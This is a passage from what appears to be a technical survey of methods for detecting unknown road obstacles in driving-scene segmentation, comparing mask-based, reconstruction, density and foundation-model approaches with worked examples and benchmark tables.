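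An unknown object can also be missed if weak scores from enough classes add up. RbA only ranks pixels and is not a true probability, since the kerb's two terms add up to nearly 1 and stronger overlapping scores would push the sum above 1.

### How much comes from the masks?

Most of RbA's improvement over earlier scores came from its underlying network, Mask2Former. On RoadAnomaly, the standardized maximum logit on an older per-pixel network had an AUPRC of 25.8%. The plain maximum logit on Mask2Former reached 77.3%, and RbA, also without stand-ins, reached 78.5%.

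The RbA formula had a larger effect on false alarms. It lowered FPR95 from 16.9% to 11.8% on RoadAnomaly and from 22.1% to 10.6% on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images.

The jump also depends on the backbone, another name for the encoder, and not only on masks. When Nayal and colleagues varied the backbone without using stand-ins, RbA's AUPRC on RoadAnomaly was 78.5% with Swin-B, a transformer, but 38.1% with ResNet101 and 21.6% with WideResNet38, both older convolutional networks. The WideResNet38 result is lower than the standardized maximum logit achieved without masks.

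Their final network also has one layer instead of the usual nine in its transformer decoder, the part that adapts the queries. Adding layers made the masks more accurate and improved segmentation of the known classes, but it made the class predictions worse and unknown objects harder to detect.

### Lowering every claim on a stand-in

For outlier exposure, Nayal and colleagues paste objects from just 300 COCO images into Cityscapes scenes and penalise any claim on the pasted pixels:

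loss = Σ max(0, 5 + Σₖ tanh(Lₖ(x)))²

The outer sum runs over the pasted stand-in pixels. A stand-in pixel with claims like those on the road pixel would contribute 5.75², or 33.1. One with no claims would contribute 25, so weaker claims always lower the loss.

Nayal and colleagues retrained only the small layers that produce the masks and classes, which hold 0.21% of the network's weights. Mean IoU on Cityscapes fell from 82.25% to 82.20%, compared with 75.3% when the same network was trained with PEBAL's loss function. It fell to 80.8% when they retrained the whole network, and to 81.3% when they pasted objects into 40% of the images instead of 10%. The training setup may therefore partly explain why Shoeb and colleagues measured a larger drop of 2.5 points.

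### Other ways to use the masks

*Maskomaly* (2023) needs no training beyond that of the original Mask2Former. It treats each known-class mask as a yes-or-no decision and flags the pixels that lie outside all of them. With a mask threshold of 0.5, the road pixel (0.98) is inside the road mask, while the sofa (0.09 and 0.10) is outside both masks. The method then softens the result according to how uncertain the dominant mask is. To avoid false alarms at kerbs, it assigns a fixed low score wherever two known masks overlap.

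*On Advantages of Mask-Level Recognition for Outlier-Aware Segmentation* (Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić, 2023) presents EAM, which computes an anomaly score for each region and combines these scores at each pixel. Its uncertainty measure is designed to reduce false alarms at class borders. Grcić and colleagues attribute EAM's success to pooling evidence from many pixels into one decision about a region. When EAM trains with stand-ins for unknown objects, it uses the existing "no object" class to teach the masks to avoid those stand-ins.

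Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, object to that use of "no object". Unused queries are normal in every image, so the answer would have to cover both an idle query and a dangerous obstacle. Their method, UNO, adds a separate "negative" class for stand-in objects. Each query gets a score uᵢ, which the masks then spread over the pixels:

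uᵢ = pᵢ(negative) − max pᵢ(k)

UNO(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ(x) · uᵢ

The maximum covers only the 19 known classes. The road query from the earlier example has a uᵢ of −0.99, so the road pixel scores 0.98 × (−0.99), or −0.97. Now suppose another query marks the sofa with a mask value of 0.95 and assigns 0.80 to "negative" and 0.10 to its highest-scoring known class. Its uᵢ is 0.70, so it contributes 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.67. The faint road and wall masks subtract 0.18, for a total of 0.49. If the sofa resembled none of the stand-ins and no query marked it, the total would be −0.18, still well above the road pixel's −0.97.

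UNO can therefore flag an object either because it resembles a stand-in or because no known class fits. On RoadAnomaly, the "negative" part alone had an AUPRC of 80.4%, the known-class part 66.2% and the combination 88.5%. The known-class part raises false alarms along class borders, and the "negative" part flags some known objects, but many of these errors cancel out when the two scores are added.

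*Unmasking Anomalies in Road Scene Segmentation* (2023) describes Mask2Anomaly, which changes the network itself. Ordinary masked attention confines each query to its own region, but Mask2Anomaly lets it use the background too. A contrastive loss pushes the scores of stand-in masks and known regions apart by a set margin. After detection, a filter removes false alarms by distinguishing countable "things", such as cars, from continuous "stuff", such as road or sky. A longer account, *Mask2Anomaly* (2023), warns that performance can vary considerably with the choice of stand-ins.

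### Results on the two obstacle sets

By 2025, mask-based methods held four of the five highest AUPRC values in Shoeb and colleagues' RoadObstacle21 comparison. Methods built on large pretrained models have since become the main line of research, according to *SAFe*. In the table, the UNO and EAM results without real stand-ins come from Delić and colleagues, who don't list component scores. The rest come from Shoeb and colleagues.

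| Method | Stand-ins | AUPRC | FPR95 | Average sIoU | Average PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Real objects | 95.1% | 0.08% | 53.3% | 59.1% | 57.4% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Real objects | 93.2% | 0.20% | 55.7% | 75.4% | 68.2% |
| UNO | Real objects | 93.2% | 0.16% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| EAM | Real objects | 92.9% | 0.52% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.6% |
| UNO | Generated patches | 89.0% | 0.6% | – | – | – |
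| RbA | None | 87.9% | 3.33% | 47.4% | 56.2% | 50.4% |
| EAM | None | 66.9% | 17.9% | – | – | – |

The two RbA rows probably overstate what stand-ins contributed. Nayal and colleagues' own paper reports the same result without stand-ins, but only 91.8% AUPRC and 0.5% FPR95 with them, using Swin-B. That is a gain of four points in AUPRC instead of seven. Shoeb and colleagues write that RbA used Swin-L, a larger backbone, so the higher figures they report may come from a later model.

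Neither comparison includes a RoadObstacle21 result for Maskomaly. On RoadAnomaly21, where the objects are larger, Delić and colleagues list its AUPRC as 93.4%, compared with 86.1% for RbA without stand-ins and 90.9% with them.

RbA is the only one of these methods in Shoeb and colleagues' LostAndFound-NoKnown table. Its AUPRC is 79.3% and its mean F1 of 59.3% is the second highest, but its FPR95 is 22.6%, which means only about 3% of the pixels it flags at that threshold would belong to an obstacle. DenseHybrid, a per-pixel method, has a slightly lower AUPRC of 78.7% but an FPR95 of 2.1%.

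One plausible reason for a high FPR95 is that mask-based methods tend to miss whole objects. If a known-class query covers a box on the road, nearly all of the box's pixels get scores similar to those of ordinary road. A small share of boxes missed this way is enough to raise FPR95 sharply.

### Pixels or whole objects

On RoadObstacle21, UNO's AUPRC is about two points lower than RbA's, but its mean F1 is 20 points higher. RbA probably misses or only partly covers more small obstacles and raises more small false alarms, and these errors involve too few pixels to change AUPRC much.

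UNO's regions also match the obstacles better, with an average sIoU of 71%, against 53% for RbA. UNO would probably give a planner a more useful outline for steering around a sofa, though the difference matters less if the car only has to brake. RbA still ranks individual pixels slightly better.

The extra class explains only part of the gap. UNO learned the known classes from both Cityscapes and Vistas, a more varied street dataset, while the original RbA used only Cityscapes. EAM, by some of the same researchers as UNO, has almost the same Cityscapes accuracy. It lacks the extra class, but its mean F1 is only two points lower than UNO's.

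In the conference version of *RbA*, Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) also tested the harder task of separating individual objects, using COCO with 20% of the known object classes removed from training. They treated each connected flagged region as one object, so two boxes side by side would count as one. Panoptic quality, which measures how well a method finds and outlines objects, was 24.8% for the unknown objects, against 11.3% for an earlier method.

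### When a known class claims the object

These methods fail when a query assigns an unknown object to a known class. For example, if the car query covers a toy car with a mask value of 0.90 and a "car" probability of 0.95, the class score is 0.86 and RbA is −0.69, close to the −0.75 of ordinary road.

Nayal and colleagues show several failures of this kind. Their network predicted toy cars as real cars, distant animals as pedestrians, and parts of tractors and boats as known vehicles. Labelling a deer as a pedestrian is a fairly mild error, since the car should avoid both, but mistaking a toy car for a real one is more troublesome. A toy 18 cm wide at 10 metres looks as wide as a 1.8-metre car at 100 metres, so a system that estimated distance from the usual size of a car could brake far too late. Nayal and colleagues suggest that depth or scale information may be necessary to tell them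 apart.

Small objects are another weakness of mask-based networks. Delić and colleagues describe Fishyscapes Lost & Found as very challenging for these methods because it includes small anomalies. On its test images, UNO had an FPR95 of 2.7% with real stand-ins but 55.1% with generated ones, and EAM had 39.2% even with real ones. RbA's single decoder layer adapts the queries using a feature map 32 times coarser than the image, on which the sofa at 100 metres would be little more than one cell wide. The masks use a finer map, so the road mask could still leave a hole for the sofa, but only if it doesn't smooth over such a small gap.

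Shoeb and colleagues add two practical objections. The scores depend on how Mask2Former's queries specialise, so engineers usually can't transfer them to a different kind of segmentation network already running in a car. RbA, UNO and EAM also used Swin-L, which has about 200 million parameters. Shoeb and colleagues consider that too many for real-time use on a vehicle's limited hardware. A smaller backbone would run faster, but the large differences between backbones in RbA's tests suggest it could also detect far less.

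## Can a model of the normal scene expose what does not belong?

Mask-based methods can miss a toy car because they rely on the same network that misclassified it as a real car. Other methods model what an ordinary street looks like and flag whatever doesn't fit. In principle, this requires no examples of unknown objects. Reconstruction methods redraw the scene and compare the result with the camera image, while density methods estimate how common each part of the image is in the training data.

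### Redrawing a street from its labels

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) reports that autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, tend to output a slightly worse copy of the whole image, including any obstacle. This weakens the obvious design, in which an autoencoder that has only learned to rebuild roads should rebuild a sofa badly.

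They therefore discarded everything except the class labels. A segmentation network first labels every pixel, and a generator trained on Cityscapes draws a new street from the label map alone. If the network labelled the sofa "road", the generator draws empty asphalt in its place. But the label "car" doesn't specify a colour, so a red car may be redrawn in grey, and subtracting one image from the other would flag the car. A second network, the discrepancy network, learns to distinguish mislabelled objects from harmless differences like this. To train it, Lis and colleagues gave some known objects in Cityscapes a random wrong label, redrew the street and had the network find the altered objects.

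The method sometimes fails when an unknown object resembles a known class. In one example, the segmentation network labelled animals as people, and the discrepancy network missed them. The car's label map would still contain an obstacle, though. The method also wrongly flagged an unusual fence and a dark sky.

In *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021) identified another weakness of redrawing. Redrawing works reasonably well when the segmentation network gives an unknown object one wrong label or blends it into the road. It fails when the network breaks the object into fragments with several labels, because the generator can't draw anything sensible from them. Softmax entropy tends to be high for these fragments and is often low in the other two cases, so their method, SynBoost, gives the comparison network both the redrawn image and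 the entropy. It also adds a perceptual difference, which compares the features that a pretrained network computes from the original and redrawn images, so that shape counts for more than colour.

On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test images, SynBoost reached an AUPRC of 43.2%, compared with 5.7% for plain resynthesis with the same segmentation network and generator. Much of the gain came from different training examples. On the validation images, adding Cityscapes void objects as examples of anomalies raised AUPRC from 15% to 39%, and the uncertainty maps raised it to 58%. Averaging the result with the raw uncertainty maps lowered AUPRC to 55% but cut FPR95 from 66% to 40%. Void objects had made Maximized Entropy worse, so they seem more useful for training a separate comparison network than for retraining the segmentation network.

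### Erasing obstacles from the road

Road surfaces vary less than whole streets, which makes them easier to model. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) erases squares of road measuring 200 by 200 pixels and uses an inpainting network to fill each one from its surroundings. If a box lies entirely inside the square, the surroundings contain only asphalt, so the network fills the square with asphalt. If part of the box sticks out, the network may reconstruct the rest. The squares therefore overlap by 70%, and the method averages the results at each pixel, giving more weight to squares centred near it.

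A discrepancy network again compares the two images. Lis and colleagues trained it on people, vehicles and traffic signs cut out of Cityscapes and pasted onto the road as small obstacles. They also added noise to the training images, because Cityscapes roads are smooth and the network would otherwise react to any rough surface. They then removed or replaced parts of the method and tested it on six daylight scenes they had recorded.

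| Version | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% | 2.3% |
| No inpainting, camera image supplied twice | 81.9% | 2.8% |
| No added noise in training | 77.7% | 14.8% |
| Redrawing from labels instead of inpainting | 69.9% | 8.4% |
| No discrepancy network, colour difference only | 15.3% | 40.2% |

The difference in the second row is only 2.8 points, though Lis and colleagues take it as confirmation that inpainting matters. The added noise contributed more than the inpainting, and a network given no reconstruction did better than one given a street redrawn from labels. Most of the method's success apparently came from training on pasted objects, so it closely resembles outlier exposure, with known objects standing in for unknown ones.

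The method needs to know where the road is. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test images, FPR95 was 1.0% when people outlined the road but 99.1% when a segmentation network did, which left some obstacles outside the road region. Lis and colleagues argue that leaving obstacles out is safe because a car won't drive where it detects no road, but this is true only if the planner treats every gap in the road region as blocked.

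### Rebuilding the road from four numbers

*Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* (Vojir, Sipka and colleagues, 2021) introduced JSRNet, which again uses an autoencoder but prevents it from copying obstacles. JSRNet compresses the features of a frozen segmentation network to four numbers at each location and rebuilds the image from those. It is trained to rebuild road accurately and everything else badly.

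To measure the error, JSRNet compares small windows of the rebuilt image (u) and the camera image (v) by their structural similarity:

SSIM = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂))

Here μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² its variance and σᵤᵥ the covariance of the two windows, while c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical windows score 1. If the network rebuilds a patch as flat grey with the correct mean brightness, the formula reduces to c₂ / (σᵥ² + c₂), where c₂ is 0.0009. The similarity is then 0.90 if the camera image shows smooth asphalt with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.08 if it shows an object with a standard deviation of 0.1. But coarse gravel with the same standard deviation as the object would also score 0.08, unless the network had learned to rebuild gravel.

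Two small layers combine this error with the segmentation network's 19 logits to produce the final score. Vojir and colleagues trained the layers with random polygons placed on the road, filled with either a random colour or a piece of the image from outside the road.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove artificial noise from normal data, offer another way to measure the same kind of failure. A detector can add noise to a new image or its features, use the model to estimate that noise, and take the error at each pixel as the anomaly score. DOoD is the main example in the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues.

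### Rare features

Density methods skip the redrawing. Embedding density, one of the first methods for finding unknown objects in street scenes, takes the features h inside a segmentation network and estimates how common they are with a normalizing flow. This is a chain of reversible functions, together called f, that transforms the complicated distribution of the features into a standard bell curve N. Because f is reversible, the density of the original features follows directly:

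ln p(h) = ln N(f(h)) + ln |det ∂f/∂h|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around h. Training adjusts f so that features from normal images get a high density. The anomaly score is −ln p(h).

Suppose a single feature averages 10 on ordinary asphalt, with a standard deviation of 2, and f(h) = (h − 10)/2. A typical asphalt pixel then scores 1.6. Cobblestones with a value of 16 and a sofa with a value of 4 both lie three standard deviations from the average, so both score 6.1. The likelihood ratio in UEM is meant to tell such cases apart.

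A flow can also assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images. Shoeb and colleagues point to image-classification studies in which generative models trained on one dataset gave higher likelihood to images from another dataset than to images from their own.

Flows can also generate stand-ins for unknown obstacles. NFlowJS pastes flow-generated patches into street scenes and trains a segmentation network to give all classes equal probability on those patches. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) ranked NFlowJS as the best camera-based method of its time.

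### From familiar to unfamiliar roads

LostAndFound-NoKnown closely resembles Cityscapes, whereas RoadObstacle21 includes unfamiliar road surfaces, snow and poor light. Shoeb and colleagues' results on the two sets show how well each method still works when conditions differ from those in Cityscapes.

| Method | LostAndFound-NoKnown AUPRC | RoadObstacle21 AUPRC | LostAndFound-NoKnown FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 |
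|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density | 61.7% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 46.4% |
| JSRNet | 74.2% | 28.1% | 6.6% | 28.9% |
| Image resynthesis | 57.1% | 37.7% | 8.8% | 4.7% |
| DOoD (diffusion) | 79.5% | 64.3% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| FlowEneDet (flow) | 79.8% | 73.7% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| DaCUP | 81.4% | 81.5% | 7.4% | 1.1% |

Embedding density dropped almost to the random level of 0.3%. Its component scores suggest that the drop came more from false detections on the road than from missed obstacles. The average sIoU barely changed, from 37.8% to 35.6%, so its flagged regions matched the obstacles about as well as before. But the average PPV fell from 35.2% to 2.9%, which means that nearly everything it flagged was ordinary road. Lis and colleagues found the same collapse on their own daylight scenes, where embedding density had an AUPRC of at most 2.3%. They attribute this to the method treating new road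 textures as anomalies.

JSRNet learned its road surfaces from Cityscapes, so it has a similar problem. At 95% recall on RoadObstacle21, it would flag more than a quarter of the road.

RoadObstacle21 also has more varied obstacles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of domain shift. Not every flow fails on it, since FlowEneDet loses only six points. According to Shoeb and colleagues, FlowEneDet trains on the segmentation network's own output, with correctly classified pixels as normal examples and misclassified ones as negative examples. This may teach it something about difficult road pixels that a flow wouldn't learn from normal features alone.

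### What DaCUP adds

In *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches*, Vojíř and Matas (2023) trace JSRNet's weakness to its small bottleneck, which can't represent asphalt, gravel and cobblestones at once. DaCUP, their successor to JSRNet, first turns each location into a longer list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls the embedding of a road location towards those of the most similar road locations and pushes it away from everything else, so cobblestones and asphalt can form separate groups. This let Vojíř and Matas also train on BDD100K, a more varied collection of driving images.

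DaCUP also compares each location with the road in the current image. It averages the embeddings of all the locations that appear to be road, giving ē, and computes the distance

d(x) = ‖ē − e(x)‖

Suppose the embedding is a single number: 0 for the asphalt in the training data, 6 for snow and 9 for a box. Compared with the training asphalt, snow looks almost as strange as the box. On a snow-covered road, the average ē is close to 6, so the snow has a distance of about 0 and the box a distance of about 3. The average fits less well when snow covers only half the road.

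The third addition is a filter that repaints suspicious areas from their surroundings and checks whether the result matches the original. The benchmark scores don't separate the effects of these additions from those of more varied training data, but together they removed the drop on RoadObstacle21. The method still isn't precise enough for a car, because at an FPR95 of 1.1%, about four in five flagged pixels would be ordinary road. Vojíř and Matas name small and distant objects as its main weakness.

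### Shadows, markings and repaired asphalt

Reconstruction detects things that are hard to predict, whether or not they are dangerous to hit. A lane marking usually continues on both sides of an erased square, so an inpainting network can fill in the missing part. But a dark patch of repaired asphalt wholly inside the square would be missing from the reconstruction, just as a box would. To avoid a false alarm, the comparison network then has to recognise from appearance alone that the patch is flat.

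Vojíř and Matas describe lane markings that a detector accepts in sunlight but flags where a shadow falls across them. DaCUP's filter is meant to dismiss these false alarms, because the inpainting network can restore the missing part from the rest of the marking. The filter also improved several other methods. However, it relies on an obstacle looking unlike anything nearby, so it might dismiss one of several similar rocks on the road.

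Some false alarms remain with these corrections. Zhao and colleagues note that JSRNet still flags thin structures and is sensitive to poor image quality. In falling snow, the AUPRC of road inpainting dropped from 85.4% to 54.6%, although most of the other methods Lis and colleagues tested scored below 3%. Snowflakes can look like obstacles, and a drop of water on the lens can hide part of the road. The noise and blurring that helped in daylight made detection worse in the snow, so the same correction doesn't suit every domain shift.

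### Several passes per image

Shoeb and colleagues consider computing time a key disadvantage of reconstruction, because the system has to segment the image, redraw it and compare the two versions in turn. SynBoost took 1.51 seconds per image on a graphics card from 2017, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 50 metres. However, the segmentation network took 1.26 seconds of that, and the redrawing and comparison added only 0.26. A version with lighter networks took 0.175 seconds, or about 6 metres of travel, but its AUPRC on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images was 36.0%, compared with 55.1% for the full version.

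The amount of computation also depends on the design. With 70% overlap, road inpainting repaints a typical pixel about 11 times. JSRNet adds one small decoder to a segmentation network that the car may already be running, and Vojir and colleagues describe the extra computation as minimal.

### Reconstruction since 2025

Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interest in reconstruction had declined, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* still described it in July 2026 as computationally demanding and less suitable for real-time use. But the idea has partly returned in Dinomaly, an industrial inspection method that reconstructs the features of a large pretrained vision model instead of the image. Shadows and colours that don't affect those features shouldn't much affect the comparison between the original and the reconstruction.

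*AD4AD* (2026), a benchmark that tests such inspection methods on driving scenes, found that Dinomaly located anomalies best, with a pixel-level AP of 66%. Its anomaly maps followed object outlines closely and raised few false alarms on normal surroundings. But Dinomaly tended to miss tiny or distant objects, which *AD4AD* attributes to the coarse patches that such models use, and it produced wrong maps on some curves. Researchers have also returned to density estimation, modeling how common features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, are in normal scenes.

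## What do large pretrained vision models add?

DINOv3 is a foundation model, a large model trained once on a broad collection of images and reused by others for many tasks. Detectors of unknown objects use several such models. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 convert small patches of an image into features, which a detector can compare with those of ordinary streets. Meta's Segment Anything (SAM) outlines whatever lies under a given point without naming it. OpenAI's CLIP rates how well an image matches a text, so a detector can compare a suspicious region with phrases such as "a photo of a car".

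### Two numbers for each patch

Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024) designed *PixOOD*, a detector that needs no stand-ins for unknown objects. They argue that choosing stand-ins means assuming what anomalies look like, which contradicts the meaning of "anomaly".

PixOOD leaves the DINOv2 encoder frozen, so its weights stay as Meta trained them. The encoder describes each patch of 14 by 14 pixels with 1,024 numbers. Estimating how common a patch is among so many dimensions takes a lot of data, and guessing where unknown patches would lie is harder still. PixOOD therefore reduces the description to two numbers for each known class c:

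z꜀ = (f꜀, d꜀)

The logit f꜀ comes from a small network that learned the Cityscapes classes, and d꜀ is the distance from the patch's features to the nearest prototype of the class.

A prototype is a feature vector that represents many similar training patches. Each class needs many prototypes because its parts can look very different. A wheel and a windscreen both belong to "car", for example, but their average would resemble neither. PixOOD's forerunner, GROOD, worked on whole images and used a single average per class (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023, *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*). PixOOD finds its prototypes with a gradual form of k-means clustering. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it uses 1,000 per class.

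PixOOD then fits a two-dimensional bell curve to the z꜀ values of the training patches from class c. It has no data on unknown patches, so it assumes a very broad bell curve centred on zero. The ratio of the two densities shows how much better the known class explains the patch:

r(z꜀) = p(z꜀ | known) / p(z꜀ | unknown)

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the patches with the lowest ratios misses as few unknown patches as possible for a given share of false alarms, provided both curves are accurate. To make the ratio easier to interpret, PixOOD converts it into F꜀(r), the share of class c's training patches with a ratio of r or less. The anomaly score is high only if no class explains the patch:

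s = 1 − max over c of F꜀(r(z꜀))

Suppose ordinary road patches have an average logit of 12, with a standard deviation of 2, and an average distance of 5, with a standard deviation of 1. A patch of worn asphalt with a logit of 10 and a distance of 7 is one standard deviation from the average logit and two from the average distance. A sofa patch with a logit of 8 and a distance of 9 is two and four standard deviations away. If the two numbers vary independently and the curve for unknown patches is nearly flat, the share of road patches at least as unusual as the asphalt is exp(−(1² + 2²)/2), or 8.2%. For the sofa, it is exp(−(2² + 4²)/2), or 0.005%. If no other class fits better, each patch's score is one minus this share, which is 0.918 for the asphalt and 0.99995 for the sofa.

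An engineer who accepts false alarms on 1% of road patches can therefore set the threshold to 0.99 without any images of obstacles. Most other scores need labelled obstacles to set a threshold. But the 1% rate holds only for roads like those in the training data, and snow or cobblestones could raise it.

The later journal article, *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025), adds a unified score, which uses the highest logit and the nearest prototype of any class. This score sets one error limit for all training patches instead of one per class. A rare class such as "bicycle" could then have a false-alarm rate far above 1% without raising the overall rate much. The unified score works better when every class matters, while the separate scores suit a search limited to the road.

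In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, PixOOD has an AUPRC of 88.9% on RoadObstacle21, the highest of any method without stand-ins, and an FPR95 of 0.3%. Its outlines are less accurate. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, on average 78% of each flagged region lies on an obstacle, but the average sIoU is only 30%, probably because the patches are too coarse for small objects.

PixOOD does much worse on RoadAnomaly21, which includes the road's surroundings. *SAFe* lists its AUPRC there as 68.9% and its FPR95 as 54.3%. Some of the false alarms may be reasonable. Vojíř and colleagues show PixOOD flagging power cables. These belong to none of the 19 classes, but the standard benchmarks don't label them as anomalies.

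### Densities, outlines and five words

SAFe, from September 2026, also works without stand-ins and keeps its pretrained models frozen. Like embedding density, it uses normalizing flows to estimate how common the features at each location are. But instead of mapping all normal features to one bell curve, SAFe gives each of the 19 classes its own curve and adds up the densities, weighting each class by its frequency P(y) in the training images:

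p(z) = Σ_y p(z | y) · P(y)

A location with a low p(z) fits none of the classes well and gets a high anomaly score. In a test with a single flow, using the class labels in this way raised AUPRC from 58.0% to 68.7%.

The full SAFe method uses two DINOv3 encoders. The vision transformer (ViT) relates every patch to the whole image, while ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, preserves more local detail. SAFe trains one flow on the transformer's features and two on features from different ConvNeXt stages, then puts the three results on a common scale and adds them. Averaged over three validation sets, AUPRC was 77.5% with the transformer flow alone, 75.9% with the two ConvNeXt flows and 82.5% with all three flows.

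The flows treat each location separately, so a sofa's scores can be patchy. SAFe therefore prompts SAM 3, the newest version of Segment Anything, with a regular grid of points and averages the anomaly scores within each outline it produces. If the three locations on a distant sofa score 9, 1 and 8, averaging gives each of them 6, so the middle one no longer scores low. But if the outline also includes 15 road locations that score 0, the average drops to 1.

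SAM 3 also accepts text prompts. SAFe prompts it with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives every pixel in the resulting masks the lowest score in the image. In one published example, this removes a false alarm on a drawing on the road. The same step could hide a real obstacle if SAM 3 included it in the "road" mask.

On RoadObstacle21, SAFe reaches an AUPRC of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 0.04%. At 95% recall, it would wrongly flag about 320 road pixels per image, and about 88% of all flagged pixels would belong to an obstacle. RbA with stand-ins is close behind, at 95.1% and 0.08%. SAFe beats PixOOD, which also uses no stand-ins, by 6.6 points of AUPRC. It also separates individual objects better than UGainS on the OoDIS version of this dataset, with an object-level AP of 41.7% against 27.2%. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image.

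SAM 3 accounts for much of the improvement on small objects, and it can be added to other detectors without retraining them. The table compares three methods with and without SAM 3 on the RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images.

| Method | RoadAnomaly AUPRC | RoadAnomaly FPR95 | Lost & Found AUPRC | Lost & Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 88.5% → 88.6% | 7.4% → 7.6% | 81.8% → 89.1% | 1.3% → 1.1% |
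| PixOOD | 66.4% → 77.8% | 27.9% → 14.9% | 40.6% → 73.1% | 8.9% → 5.2% |
| SAFe | 89.7% → 93.7% | 7.6% → 5.8% | 60.4% → 81.3% | 2.5% → 11.0% |

On Lost & Found, SAFe raised AUPRC by 21 points but more than quadrupled FPR95. *SAFe* describes the higher FPR95 as a trade-off that the gain in AUPRC offsets, but that is doubtful for a car. A likely explanation is that SAM 3 merged a few small obstacles with the surrounding road or included them in the "road" mask. That would make those obstacles almost impossible to find and the remaining ones stand out more clearly. UNO, which learned from stand-ins, is still better on this dataset by both measures.

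### What the choice of encoder shows

*SAFe* also compares encoders, with a single flow and without SAM 3. Its figures are averages over RoadAnomaly and the two Fishyscapes validation sets, so they don't apply directly to RoadObstacle21.

| Pretraining | Encoder | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | Swin-L | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet labels | ConvNeXt-L | 51.9% | 17.7% |
| DINOv3 | ConvNeXt-L | 68.7% | 7.8% |
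| DINOv2 | ViT-L | 74.3% | 8.8% |
| DINOv3 | ViT-L | 77.5% | 3.4% |

The 50-point gap between Swin-L and the DINOv3 transformer has more than one cause. Swin-L was trained to predict ImageNet's labels, while DINOv3 was trained without labels on far more images. The architectures also differ. Both are transformers, but Swin-L mostly relates patches within small windows.

The two ConvNeXt-L rows give a fairer estimate of what pretraining contributes, because the architecture is the same. DINOv3 pretraining raises AUPRC by 16.8 points and cuts FPR95 by more than half. Even this comparison can't separate the effect of learning without labels from the effect of more images.

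Architecture also matters, but neither transformers nor ConvNeXt-L is consistently better. With DINOv3 pretraining, the transformer beats ConvNeXt-L by 8.8 points, whereas with ImageNet labels, Swin-L trails ConvNeXt-L by 24.3 points. The claim in *SAFe* that self-supervision matters more than architecture therefore holds for only some pairs in the table.

An encoder that scores low in this test can still be useful for finding unknown objects. Swin-L, for example, is the encoder in UNO, which averages 89.4% on the same three datasets without SAM 3. UNO adapts the encoder to street scenes and stand-ins. SAFe's test uses the encoder's original features, so it shows which features work well without further training.

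Newer pretrained models don't always perform better, either. De Martino and colleagues tested small encoders in an accelerated version of PixOOD and measured an AUPRC on LostAndFound of 87.5% with DINOv2 but 78.9% with DINOv3.

### Objects without an outline

LR had the highest mean F1 on RoadObstacle21 in Shoeb and colleagues' comparison. It uses features from SAM and detects obstacles by scoring whole segments instead of single pixels. Like UEM, it bases the score on the ratio of two densities, one for stand-in objects and one for known classes.

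Estimating the two densities separately is difficult, but a classifier can estimate their ratio directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this trick for pixels. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | unknown) / p(x | known) = [P(unknown | x) / P(known | x)] · [P(known) / P(unknown)]

If a classifier trains on equal numbers of stand-in and known pixels, the last factor is 1. When the classifier gives a pixel a 90% chance of being unknown, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

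LR produces few false alarms because it judges whole segments. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, an average of 96% of each region it flags lies on an obstacle, and its mean F1 is 72.6%, both the best values in the comparison. Yet its FPR95 there is 100%. Shoeb and colleagues point out that SAM outlines an object only if it receives a prompt for it, and an object without an outline never gets its own score. If such objects make up more than 5% of the obstacle pixels, they could be enough to explain the 100%. Few false alarms alongside an FPR95 of 100% would fit this explanation, but the scores alone don't prove it.

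This could easily happen if the prompts are widely spaced. Suppose a system prompts SAM at one point every 64 pixels in both directions. The sofa at 100 metres measures 46 by 18 pixels, so it would contain a point in only about (46/64) × (18/64), or 20%, of possible positions. A point every 16 pixels would always hit it, but would require 16 times as many prompts.

Prompts can also come from another anomaly detector, as in UGainS. This focuses segmentation on suspicious regions, merges fragments into whole objects and removes some false alarms. But Shoeb and colleagues note that it cannot recover objects the first detector misses.

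*Finding Dino* (2024) uses CutLER, a model that outlines foreground objects without prompts. The method compares each pixel's features with prototypes of the known classes, then flags an outlined object if most of its pixels are unlike any of them. To score the pixels, it rescales the similarities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If it does this separately for each image, the pixel least similar to the known classes gets the maximum anomaly score even on an empty road, so the method also relies on the outlines to filter out false alarms.

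### Text prompts and road layout

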